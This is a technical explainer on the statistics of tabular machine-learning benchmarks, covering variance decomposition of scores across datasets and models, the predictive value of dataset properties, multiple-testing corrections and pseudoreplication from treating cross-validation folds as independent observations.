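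Interactions are larger for calibration. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into 15 groups by stated probability and averaging the gap between stated probability and observed frequency over the groups. The interaction accounts for about 11% of the variance in this expected calibration error, whether they used only the predicted class or all classes.

In regression, the interaction between model and dataset accounts for 4.5% of the variation in R² but 27.8% of the variation in coverage error. A 90% prediction interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, and coverage error measures how far the actual rate is from 90%. The models therefore predict well on much the same datasets, but they differ more in which datasets they produce reliable intervals for.

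### Why the choice of model still matters

A dataset share of 97% does not make the choice of model unimportant. In an invented benchmark, two models have these accuracies on four datasets:

| Dataset | Model P | Model Q | Mean | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

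The dataset effects are +0.16, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.16. Their squares add up to 0.0562, and with two models the dataset sum of squares is 2 × 0.0562 = 0.1124. The model effects are +0.02 and −0.02, which over four datasets gives 4 × 0.0008 = 0.0032. All eight interactions are 0.01 in size, which gives 8 × 0.0001 = 0.0008. The dataset's share of the total is 96.6%, the model's 2.7% and the interaction's 0.7%. Yet P beats Q on every dataset, and averages 18 errors per 100 items where Q averages 22.

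The dataset effect is part of both models' scores, so it cancels when one subtracts Q's score from P's, leaving only the model effects and the interactions. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, derives the variance across datasets of the gap between two models' scores. This variance depends on noise and on how differently the two models respond to a dataset's properties.

For the same reason, shared difficulty does not appear in the reliability coefficient that Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use for rankings of AI agents. For models scored on the same n datasets, it reduces to:

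reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ n)

A reliability near 1 means that new datasets of the same kind would give nearly the same ranking. Suppose the model's share of the variation in accuracy in TabReliBench were 0.1%. The model effect has 10 degrees of freedom and the interaction has 159 × 10 = 1,590, so F would be (0.1 ÷ 10) ÷ (2.28 ÷ 1,590), or about 7. The estimated reliability would be 1 − 1/F, or 0.86, so a factor that explains a thousandth of the variation could still produce a fairly stable ranking.

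The actual ranks also differ consistently. Among all 16 methods, the foundation models' accuracy ranks, averaged over the 160 datasets, range from 4.7 for LimiX-2 to 9.4 for TabDPT1.1. The best classical method has an average rank of 11.3.

The interaction matters to anyone with a single dataset. Given the spread of the scores, an interaction share of 2.3% corresponds to typical deviations of about two percentage points of accuracy, more than the 1.5 points between the highest and lowest median among the foundation models. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) found in TabArena's results that averages favour models that do decently everywhere and make models with unique strengths on particular datasets look mediocre.

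### Shares change with the datasets and models

The shares change when the invented benchmark includes different datasets or models, even though P's and Q's scores stay the same. Model R, a third model, scores 0.15 below the average of P and Q on every dataset.

| What the benchmark includes | Dataset | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets 1 to 4, models P and Q | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
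| Datasets 2 and 3, models P and Q | 83.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Datasets 1 to 4, models P, Q and R | 72.5% | 27.2% | 0.3% |

Removing the easiest and the hardest dataset makes the model's share of the variance five times as large, and adding a weak model makes it ten times as large. P's average lead over Q is 0.04 in all three rows.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same effect when they repeated their decomposition with the five classical configurations included. In classification, datasets still dominated the predictive metrics because the classical methods' median accuracies, 0.880 to 0.893, are close to those of the foundation models. In regression, the model and interaction shares grew substantially because the foundation models have median R² values of 0.864 to 0.899, compared with 0.736 for tuned XGBoost and 0.570 for the fixed version.

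Part of XGBoost's gap probably comes from the experimental set-up. Zhao and colleagues trained it to predict 199 quantiles of the target's distribution in at most 256 rounds, then computed the point prediction from those quantiles. If they had trained it to predict the target directly, it would probably have scored higher, and the model's share would have been smaller. However, eight of the eleven foundation models are versions of just three products (TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT), and a benchmark full of similar models leaves little variation for the model effect.

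Other samples have given very different shares. *Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* covers up to 35 models on 14 relational datasets, each with its own prediction tasks. On one of these datasets, the interaction between model and task accounted for 81.2% of the variance.

What counts as noise also depends on the question. Hardy and colleagues analysed benchmarks in which AI models work through different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Ranking reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. If a model works especially well with one scaffold, this is a real advantage for someone choosing a system, but it counts as error for someone ranking the models themselves.

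### Telling interaction from noise

When each cell has one averaged score, the interaction term includes noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)*, which studies benchmarks graded by language models, uses three runs per cell for this reason.

Zhao and colleagues went back to the five separate split scores behind each average. They added two terms to the equation: an effect of each split that all models share, and a remainder for how one model did on one split. A lasting advantage of a model on a dataset should appear in all five splits, whereas noise changes from split to split. In their model, the mean squares therefore have these expected values:

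- dataset-model interaction: noise variance + 5 × lasting interaction variance
- remainder: noise variance

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 5 estimates the lasting interaction variance. The table shows what remains of each interaction share after this correction. The last column is the estimated fraction of the interaction in the five-split averages that would persist over new splits of the same data.

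| Metric | Interaction share | Corrected share | Lasting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Calibration error, predicted class | 11.3% | 8.8% | 0.78 |
| Calibration error, all classes | 10.9% | 8.5% | 0.78 |
| R² | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.85 |
| Shape of predicted distributions | 13.2% | 12.3% | 0.93 |
| Coverage error | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.72 |
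| Coverage error in the worst subgroup | 26.0% | 4.9% | 0.19 |

Before the correction, the last two rows look alike. Afterwards, coverage error still has a large interaction, but the worst-subgroup version has almost none.

The worst-subgroup metric is noisy because it relies on few rows. It uses half of the test set to find the range of one feature where the intervals do worst, and the other half to measure coverage in that range. The range needs to contain only a fifth of the rows in the search half. With 200 rows in total, the smallest size allowed for the added datasets, this can leave about ten rows for measuring coverage, so a single row changes coverage by about ten percentage points. The lasting fraction for a single split is only 0.045, and scores would have to be averaged over about 21 splits for half of the interaction in the averages to be repeatable.

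The five splits reuse the same rows, so a model that benefits from a quirk of that data keeps its advantage in every split. The lasting fraction therefore applies to new splits of the same data, and may be too high for newly collected data from the same source.

### Shares in an earlier radiomics study

In an earlier ANOVA, the dataset accounted for a much smaller share of the variation. Decoux, Duron and colleagues (2023) analyzed large sets of measurements that software extracts from medical images in *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors*. They combined nine feature-selection methods with fourteen classifiers on ten datasets, using three train-test splits and up to three numbers of selected features, and obtained 13,020 AUC scores.

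| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 17% |
| Classifier | 10% |
| Train-test split | 9% |
| Feature selection method | 2% |
| Number of features | under 1% |
| Imaging type (CT or MRI) | under 1% |
| Interactions | 17% |
| Unexplained | 45% |

In Decoux and colleagues' results, the dataset explains more of the variation than the classifier does, although in the abstract they call the classifier the factor that explained most of it. The classifier ranks first only among the choices open to an analyst who already has a dataset.

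Several features of the design make the dataset's share smaller than in TabReliBench. The ANOVA used the score from each split without averaging, so the noise between splits stayed in the total variance. The ten datasets were also less varied because they came from only five groups of patients. Five datasets cover different regions in the chest scans of the same 693 COVID-19 patients, and two cover different muscles in one set of scans.

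Decoux and colleagues also penalised overfitting in the response variable, which was the test AUC minus the absolute difference between the training and test AUC. A classifier with a training AUC of 0.95 and a test AUC of 0.70 therefore scores 0.45, even though it ranks new patients much better than chance. The penalty probably increased the classifier's share of the variation, because classifiers differ in how closely they fit the training data.

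The small share of variance attributed to imaging type is weak evidence that imaging type doesn't matter, because each dataset uses only one type and the dataset factor already contains every difference between CT and MRI. Decoux and colleagues note that their datasets were too similar in size and proportion of positive cases for them to fully study the effect of dataset characteristics.

### Predicting scores on a new dataset

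With 160 classification datasets, Zhao and colleagues could test whether measurable properties of a dataset predict its scores. They computed 62 properties from the training data:

- 27 describe the inputs, such as the number of rows and the correlations between features
- 6 describe the classes, such as their balance
- 16 describe how features relate to classes, such as how often neighbouring rows have different labels
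- 13 come from small models fitted to the data

For regression, there were 59 similar properties.

TabReliBench splits the problem into two predictions. The first, which corresponds to the dataset effect, is how far the foundation models as a group will score above or below their usual averages on a new dataset. The second, which corresponds to the interaction, is how far each model will deviate from that group shift. If models P and Q usually score 0.82 and 0.78 but score 0.88 and 0.82 on the new dataset, the group shift is +0.05 and the deviations are +0.01 for P and −0.01 for Q.

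The main predictor was ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to reduce overfitting, which is a risk with 62 properties and only 160 datasets. Zhao and colleagues fitted it on four fifths of the datasets and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts and repeating the procedure five times. They measured the proportional reduction in squared error compared with predicting each model's usual average. A value of 0 means the properties did not help, and 1 means perfect prediction.

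The group shift was partly predictable for accuracy, the Brier score, R² and a related score for predicted distributions. Properties that relate features directly to the target helped most. It was hard to predict for coverage error. For the deviations of individual models, the reduction was close to 0 for almost every metric, even when Zhao and colleagues used all the properties or replaced ridge regression with an ensemble of decision trees.

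Noise cannot explain this failure for accuracy, because 93% of the interaction in the averages persisted over new splits. The models have lasting strengths on particular datasets, but either the 62 properties don't capture what causes them or 160 datasets are too few to learn the pattern. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) also found that dataset properties poorly predicted the gaps between model families on TabArena's 51 datasets.

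When Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, the properties explained 41% to 69% of the variation in classification scores on held-out datasets. Good predictions of this kind don't necessarily help in choosing between models, because they can come entirely from the group shift, which is the same for every model.

The typical score was most strongly associated with the share of a row's five nearest neighbours that have a different label. This share had a rank correlation of −0.78 with median accuracy over all 16 methods and 0.64 with calibration error. The number of training rows was only weakly associated with accuracy. These correlations describe the datasets in the benchmark and, unlike the prediction experiment, were not tested on held-out data. Neither analysis accounts for relationships between datasets, so the held-out results may be somewhat too good if related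 datasets were split between training and test data.

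## Regressing scores on dataset properties: 200 datasets, then a held-out test

Including the dataset as a factor in an ANOVA shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the datasets, but not which of their properties matter. To find that out, an analyst can replace the factor with measured properties and fit a regression with one row per dataset. Uddin and Lu (2024), in *Dataset meta-level and statistical features affect machine learning performance*, did this with 200 public two-class datasets, 147 from Kaggle and 53 from the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

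They scaled each attribute (input column) to run from 0 to 1 and described each dataset by seven properties. Three are the number of attributes, the number of rows, and the ratio of positives to negatives. The other four are the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, which they computed for each attribute and then averaged over the attributes. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are, so it is high when an attribute has a few extreme values.

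Each of the five algorithms had its own regression, with accuracy as the response. The table gives the coefficients for the algorithms' default settings, with p-values in brackets. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

| Property | SVM | Logistic regression | k-NN | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attributes | 0.080 (0.250) | 0.093 (0.184) | 0.041 (0.554) | 0.026 (0.716) | 0.026 (0.715) |
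| Size | 0.012 (0.870) | −0.067 (0.355) | 0.106 (0.142) | 0.050 (0.503) | 0.050 (0.503) |
| Class ratio | 0.136 (0.055) | 0.131 (0.068) | 0.140 (0.049) | 0.049 (0.506) | 0.049 (0.506) |
| Mean | 0.242 (0.054) | 0.201 (0.110) | 0.275 (0.028) | 0.003 (0.982) | 0.003 (0.982) |
| Standard deviation | 0.025 (0.744) | −0.086 (0.269) | −0.115 (0.138) | 0.069 (0.395) | 0.069 (0.396) |
| Skewness | 0.496 (0.077) | 0.401 (0.154) | 0.528 (0.059) | 0.073 (0.803) | 0.072 (0.803) |
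| Kurtosis | −0.631 (0.010) | −0.511 (0.039) | −0.640 (0.009) | −0.046 (0.858) | −0.045 (0.859) |
| R² | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kurtosis has a significant negative coefficient for the three algorithms that don't use trees. Uddin and Lu attribute this to outliers, which distort the distances that k-NN relies on and the linear relationship that logistic regression assumes. They conclude that tree-based algorithms are not sensitive to these properties.

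The table doesn't give enough support for that conclusion, because the 95% intervals for kurtosis overlap (about −1.11 to −0.15 for the SVM and −0.55 to +0.46 for the decision tree). The decision tree and random forest columns are also almost identical, which is odd because the two algorithms usually differ in accuracy. This could happen if the scores came from the training data, which a fully grown tree and a random forest both fit almost perfectly, but Uddin and Lu do not comment on the match.

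### What a standardised coefficient measures

These coefficients are standardised, so they are measured in standard deviations. The coefficient of −0.631 for kurtosis means that, with the other six properties equal, a dataset whose kurtosis is one standard deviation higher has a predicted SVM accuracy 0.631 standard deviations lower. Multiplying a coefficient by the standard deviation of accuracy and dividing by that of the property converts it to ordinary units. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and kurtosis one of 20 (invented numbers), each extra unit of kurtosis would lower predicted accuracy by 0.38 percentage points.

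Standardising lets us compare properties with different units, but the coefficients then depend on how varied the datasets are. If accuracy had the same spread and still fell by 0.38 points per unit of kurtosis, a benchmark whose kurtosis had a standard deviation of 10 would give a coefficient of about −0.32. Dataset size is especially awkward because it ranges from 19 to 319,795 rows. Uddin and Lu don't mention taking its logarithm, and without that the regression assumes that 1,000 extra rows help as much at 300,000 rows as at 100.

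The class ratio is 9 for a dataset with 90% positives, 1 for a balanced one, and 0.11 for one with 10% positives. The regression therefore treats the balanced dataset as similar to the one with few positives, although accuracy tends to rise with imbalance in either direction. When Uddin and Lu removed 27 datasets in which one class made up at least 90% of the rows, the ratio was no longer significant for any algorithm.

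### Skewness and kurtosis move together

Datasets with very skewed attributes usually have high kurtosis too, since a long tail on one side contains extreme values. Few datasets are therefore high in only one of the two, which makes it hard for the regression to separate their effects. Dividing each coefficient by its t value gives its standard error. For the SVM, the standard error is about 0.07 for the class ratio but 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.28 for skewness.

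The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures this loss of precision. For a standardised coefficient with n datasets and k properties:

standard error² = VIF × (1 − R²) ÷ (n − k − 1)

A property unrelated to the others has a VIF of 1. Dividing the squared standard errors by (1 − 0.09) ÷ 192 = 0.0047 gives a VIF of about 13 for kurtosis, 16 for skewness and 3 for the mean. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* gives 10 as a common warning level and notes that a value of 3 can indicate a problem. A VIF of 13 means the other six properties predict 92% of the variation in kurtosis.

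Such pairs often have coefficients of opposite sign, as skewness and kurtosis do here. Suppose that a dataset one standard deviation above average in kurtosis is usually 0.9 standard deviations above average in skewness. Together, the two terms then change the predicted SVM accuracy by −0.631 + 0.9 × 0.496 = −0.18 standard deviations, less than a third of the kurtosis coefficient. The full −0.631 applies to datasets with high kurtosis and average skewness, which are rare.

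Dropping one of the two predictors would give a more precise coefficient for the other, but that coefficient would describe their combined effect. An F test of both together would show whether they jointly help explain the scores, without separating their effects.

### Significant effects with a low R²

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the regression explains, and for the SVM it is 0.09. With 200 datasets, seven properties unrelated to accuracy would give an R² of 0.035 on average by fitting noise. Adjusting for this lowers the SVM's R² to 0.057. The two tree-based algorithms each have an R² of 0.01, less than expected from noise alone.

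Kurtosis is still significant. It explains about 3% of the variation in SVM accuracy beyond what the other six properties explain, and with 200 datasets, 2% is enough for a p-value below 0.05. With 2,000 datasets, 0.2% would be enough.

A regression with an adjusted R² of 0.057 is of little use for predicting accuracy on a new dataset. Even if its coefficients were exactly right, the typical error would shrink by less than 3%. Because the coefficients are noisy estimates, the expected reduction in squared error on new datasets of the same kind is only about 2%.

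### Where the datasets came from

The 200 datasets are not independent examples of tabular data. Forty-nine come from one Kaggle source of university rankings by several organisations for various years. Six more are versions of an artificial puzzle called Monk's problem. Another 66 concern diseases.

Suppose 50 ranking datasets each have a kurtosis of 1 and an accuracy of 0.95, and 150 other datasets each have a kurtosis of 5 and an accuracy of 0.80 (invented numbers). A regression on kurtosis gives a coefficient of −0.0375 per unit, although kurtosis does not vary within either group. The coefficient reflects whatever else makes rankings easy to classify. Adding the source as a factor would remove this confounding, and an analyst could also refit the regression with only one ranking dataset. Uddin and Lu removed datasets for extreme imbalance or a single dominant attribute, but not for sharing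 a source.

Preprocessing is another possible confounder. Uddin and Lu replaced unordered categories such as marital status with numbers computed from the class labels. They describe this step before the split into training and test data. If they also did it before the split, the attributes contain information about the test labels, which would raise accuracy most in datasets with many categories.

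### Correcting for 210 tests

Testing every combination of seven properties, five algorithms and the four metrics from earlier sections would take 140 tests, of which about seven would have p-values below 0.05 even if no property mattered. Uddin and Lu used only accuracy, but they ran the analysis in six variants, which differ in tuning, in how they average the attributes and in which datasets they leave out. That makes 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 tests, of which 10 or 11 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. In their tables, 40 do. However, the six variants reuse mostly the same datasets, so a false positive in one is likely to reappear in the others.

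Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy (2021), in *MultipleTesting.com*, describe two common alternatives to Bonferroni's correction. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 ÷ m, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, as Bonferroni's correction does, and finds at least as many significant results.

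The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k ÷ m. It finds the largest k that passes and accepts every result up to that rank, including any that missed their own threshold. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, so a long list will probably contain a few. Menyhart and colleagues consider the method particularly suitable for exploratory analyses.

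With five invented p-values, the thresholds are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Results accepted | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the coefficient table for the 200 datasets, none of the 35 p-values is significant after any of the three corrections. The smallest, 0.009 for kurtosis and k-NN, is above the 0.0014 threshold that Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections set for it. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the smallest q-value is 0.18, where a q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which a result would still be accepted. Even if each algorithm's seven coefficients are treated as a separate family of tests, the kurtosis p-value is above the threshold of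 0.007.

Kurtosis could still have an effect. The overall F test for the SVM, calculated from its R², gives p ≈ 0.01, so the seven properties together probably have some relationship with accuracy in this collection. But the evidence is too weak to single out kurtosis, and the shared sources make the p-values too small.

### Testing the association on held-out datasets

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticises the common assumption that a model with high explanatory power also predicts well. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) gives an example from genetics, where researchers have found many variants significantly associated with complex diseases but have had little success using them to make predictions that help patients.

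The direct check is to predict results on datasets not used in the fitting. Herre and colleagues did this in May 2026 with the 51 datasets of TabArena, to find out whether users can choose a kind of model from a dataset's properties. Their response variable was the gap between two families of models. On each train-test split, they picked the best method in each family by validation error and compared the two on the test data. They normalised the errors so that the best method on that split scored 0 and the median method scored 1, then averaged the gap over up to 30 splits to get one number per dataset.

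They screened 277 properties for each comparison, using rank correlations and the Benjamini-Hochberg method. A property also had to keep the sign of its correlation in at least 90% of 500 resamplings of the datasets. Finally, they checked whether the association remained after adjusting for five features already known to affect models: the number of rows, the number of columns, their ratio, the share of categorical columns and the share of missing values.

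In the comparison of neural networks with tree-based models, no association was significant after correction for multiple testing; the lowest q-value was 0.867. The ten strongest associations had p-values between 0.009 and 0.036, but about ten of 277 p-values should fall below 0.036 by chance.

One property remained significant after correction in each of the other two main comparisons. For foundation models against all others, it was the skewness of the columns' entropy, which measures whether a few columns have unusually varied or uniform values. For TabICLv2 against TabPFN-2.6, two foundation models, it was how well one column typically predicts another. Both properties had a correlation of −0.51 and a q-value of 0.043, and adjusting for the controls barely changed either association. However, Herre and colleagues corrected each comparison separately, and pooling all three would raise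 both q-values to about 0.06.

They then left out one dataset at a time, trained TabPFN-2.6 to predict the gap from the properties of the other 50, and checked whether it picked the right winner on the one left out. The baseline ignored the properties and picked the family that won more often on the other 50. The table gives the number of correct choices out of 51.

| Information used | Foundation vs other models | TabICLv2 vs TabPFN-2.6 | Neural networks vs trees |
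|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40 | 26 | 28 |
| Five control features | 41 | 23 | 24 |
| All 277 properties | 39 | 23 | 24 |
| Controls and all properties | 38 | 23 | 25 |
| Surviving property only | 39 | 39 | |
| Controls and surviving property | 40 | 33 | |

Using all the properties never beat the baseline. The entropy property reduced the average error in predicting the size of the gap from 0.241 to 0.217, but it did not help pick the winner. The baseline picked the right winner on 40 datasets, so a property can only improve on it by identifying the exceptions. A property that correlates with the size of the gap may not do that.

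The increase from 26 to 39 correct choices between TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 is partly circular because, as Herre and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the surviving property using all 51 datasets, including the one held out in each test. If all 277 properties were independent noise, the best of them would still have a correlation of about 0.4 with the gap and would appear to predict well in the same test. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* describes how selecting variables by significance overstates their coefficients for the same reason. A fair test would repeat the screening each time without the held-out dataset.

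An experiment by Herre and colleagues gives better evidence for this property because they set the factor themselves. They started with three useful columns and added irrelevant ones until there were 768. TabICLv2's AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.729, while TabPFN-2.6's fell only from 0.854 to 0.849. When the added columns were near-copies of each other, TabICLv2 scored 0.831 and TabPFN-2.6 0.837. These results support the idea that TabICLv2 has more trouble with many unrelated columns, but they come from a simulation with only 400 training examples.

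### Significant associations in 1,815 datasets

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, reached a more optimistic conclusion a month earlier. They collected 3,030 datasets from OpenML, Kaggle and UCI, and compared boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN on the 1,815 that TabPFN could handle. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Jiang and colleagues then compared the average properties of the datasets that each family won:

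| | Boosted trees | Neural networks | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 6,144 | 8,260 | 2,773 |
| Share of categorical columns | 44% | 57% | 37% |
| Skewness of columns (absolute) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Kurtosis of columns | 1.51 | 1.24 | 0.52 |

They tested ten properties for each of the three pairs of families. Of the 30 p-values, 15 are below 0.05, compared with one or two expected by chance. They mention no correction for multiple testing, but all 15 remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, and the 12 that are below 0.001 also remain significant under Bonferroni.

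Jiang and colleagues write that boosted trees win on datasets with significantly higher skewness and kurtosis. Their table supports this only for skewness, since the p-values for kurtosis are 0.764 against neural networks and 0.091 against TabPFN. They attribute the result to trees coping better with skewed raw data, but they transformed the numerical columns for all models in a way that removes most of the skewness. They apparently measured skewness before this step, since an example record lists a column with a skewness of 4.2. If so, the association must come largely from something else that skewed datasets have in common.

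### Why both results can be true

The number of datasets explains much of the difference. With 277 tests and about 50 datasets, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to stay significant after correction for multiple testing, whereas 0.08 is enough with 30 tests and 1,815 datasets. A property with a true correlation of 0.15 would therefore usually be significant in the larger collection and missed in the smaller one.

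Such a property would still be a poor guide for choosing a model. Boosted trees won on about 574 datasets and neural networks on about 615. For two groups of that size, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.19 standard deviations. If the property were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, the best possible rule based on it would pick the right family about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 60% would require a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁷. Jiang and colleagues print p-values below 0.001 as 0, so readers can't distinguish between these cases from their table.

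Jiang and colleagues ran all models with default settings on a single split, while Herre and colleagues included tuned versions and averaged over many splits. This difference matters because tuning can remove an association. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) reported that boosted trees do better than neural networks on large and irregular datasets. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, repeated part of that analysis on 36 of the datasets, with more tuning and better validation. The correlation between the advantage of trees and the number of rows (on a log scale) fell from 0.42 to 0.22, and the correlation with the ratio of rows to columns fell from 0.73 to −0.02. The original pattern was mostly a result of poorly tuned networks.

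McElfresh and colleagues included a test that left out one dataset at a time, but it would not have exposed this problem because the networks were poorly tuned on the held-out datasets too. A held-out test shows whether an association carries over to new datasets under the same experimental conditions, not whether it would hold if those conditions changed.

OmniTabBench's way of counting wins also favors larger families, because each family's score is the best test score among its members. There are four neural networks, three boosted-tree models and one TabPFN. If all eight models were equally good and differed only by noise, neural networks would win on half of the datasets and TabPFN on an eighth. Some of the datasets in the neural networks' column may therefore be there by luck, which would blur the differences between the averages.

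Dataset properties may predict how hard a dataset is for every model, as Zhao and colleagues found with TabReliBench, even when they barely predict which model will win. With OmniTabBench, Jiang and colleagues could test how well properties predict the winner on far more datasets than Herre and colleagues had. They could fit a rule for choosing a model on half of the 1,815 datasets and count its correct choices on the other half, keeping datasets from the same source in the same half. The rule would have to beat the score for always choosing TabPFN, which is about 34.5%.

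## Folds and repeated runs counted as independent evidence

Datasets from one source provide less evidence than their number suggests, and this is even more true of repeated scores on one dataset. Five-fold cross-validation gives a classifier five scores per dataset, so a benchmark of 21 datasets yields 105 scores. If the analyst treats these scores as independent observations, a result that chance could easily produce can appear highly significant.

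Szwed (2021), in *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, proposed a classifier based on a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes repeatedly update one another's values, and compared it with twelve standard configurations. Szwed used ANOVA and the rank-based Friedman test to check whether the 13 classifiers differ, first with one mean score per dataset and then with every fold as a separate item. The paper prints both sets of results side by side.

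| Test | 21 datasets | 105 folds |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA, accuracy | F = 1.36, p = 0.19 | F = 6.07, p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| ANOVA, macro F1 | F = 1.04, p = 0.41 | F = 4.88, p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Friedman, accuracy | p = 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | p = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Friedman, macro F1 | p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 4.7 × 10⁻³³ |

The folds column contains no additional datasets. It has the same scores before averaging.

### Why F rises almost fivefold

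With n scores per classifier, a one-way ANOVA calculates:

F = n × (variance of the classifiers' mean scores) ÷ (average variance of the scores within a classifier)

Splitting each dataset's score into five fold scores doesn't change the classifiers' means, so the variance between those means stays the same. The variance within each classifier's scores hardly changes either, because those scores vary mainly from dataset to dataset. A classifier that gets 0.97 on an easy dataset and 0.50 on a hard one will get about 0.97 five times and about 0.50 five times. Only n changes much, rising from 21 to 105.

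F therefore rises by a factor of 4.5 for accuracy and 4.7 for macro F1. These factors are below five because single folds are a little noisier than five-fold averages. The p-value for accuracy drops by a factor of about a billion. But the classifier's share of the variance, calculated from F and the degrees of freedom, is similar in both analyses, at 5.9% when datasets are the observations and 5.1% when folds are.

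Counting folds and repeated runs as independent evidence is pseudoreplication. Avoiding it requires deciding on the unit of analysis, the thing that counts as one independent observation. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions. In the tutorial's example, a network simulation records a million packet delays in one run, but the run has one random seed and one network layout, so it is one observation. The simplest remedy is to reduce each independent unit to one number and calculate means, intervals and tests from those numbers. In Szwed's benchmark that gives 21 accuracies per classifier.

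Fold scores are still useful for description. On one version of a face-recognition dataset, the fuzzy cognitive map had a mean accuracy of only 0.73, but it scored about 0.9 on four folds and almost 0 on the fifth. This suggests a failed training run rather than a generally weak classifier.

### Dataset differences left in the error term

The datasets column has the opposite problem. Szwed calls the ANOVA a repeated-measures test, which should compare the classifiers within each dataset. The published accuracies suggest that it did not. This is the ANOVA table calculated from the rounded accuracies in the paper:

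| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.336 | 12 | 0.0280 | 5% |
| Dataset | 5.024 | 20 | 0.2512 | 76% |
| Remainder | 1.263 | 240 | 0.0053 | 19% |

A repeated-measures ANOVA divides the classifier mean square by the remainder mean square, which gives F = 0.0280 ÷ 0.0053 = 5.3 and a p-value far below 0.001. Leaving the dataset out of the model adds its sum of squares to the error, so the error mean square becomes (5.024 + 1.263) ÷ 260 = 0.0242 and F falls to 1.16. The published F of 1.36 is much closer to 1.16 than to 5.3, so the ANOVA probably left the dataset differences in the error term. The match is not exact, perhaps because Szwed describes the ANOVA as based on median performance, whereas the accuracies in the paper are means.

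Blocking means including the dataset in the model so that classifiers are compared within each dataset. This removes from the comparison any difficulty that the classifiers share on a dataset. Krishnamachari recommends the same design for any nuisance condition. For example, an engineer who compares two wireless protocols on ten network layouts should run both protocols on every layout and analyse the differences.

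Comparing two classifiers shows how much precision blocking adds. Random forest has a mean accuracy of 0.788 over the 21 datasets and the decision tree 0.715, a gap of 0.073. A two-sample t-test treats the two sets of 21 accuracies as unrelated. Their standard deviations, 0.12 and 0.14, come mostly from differences in dataset difficulty, and they give the gap a standard error of 0.039. A paired test subtracts one classifier's accuracy from the other's on each dataset, and the 21 differences have a standard deviation of only 0.072.

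| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring datasets | 0.073 | 0.039 | 1.85 | 0.07 |
| Within datasets | 0.073 | 0.016 | 4.67 | 0.0001 |
| Within datasets, face images counted once | 0.058 | 0.012 | 4.8 | 0.0001 |

Random forest was ahead on 19 datasets, tied on one and behind on one. The paired p-value remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 classifiers.

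The last row accounts for another form of dependence. Three of the 21 datasets contain the same 400 face photographs, scaled to 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 28 × 28 pixels. These three have the largest gaps between random forest and the decision tree (0.29, 0.18 and 0.17), which make up 42% of the total across all 21 datasets. Averaging the three into one observation leaves 19 datasets and reduces the mean gap to 0.058. The t value rises slightly because the remaining gaps vary less.

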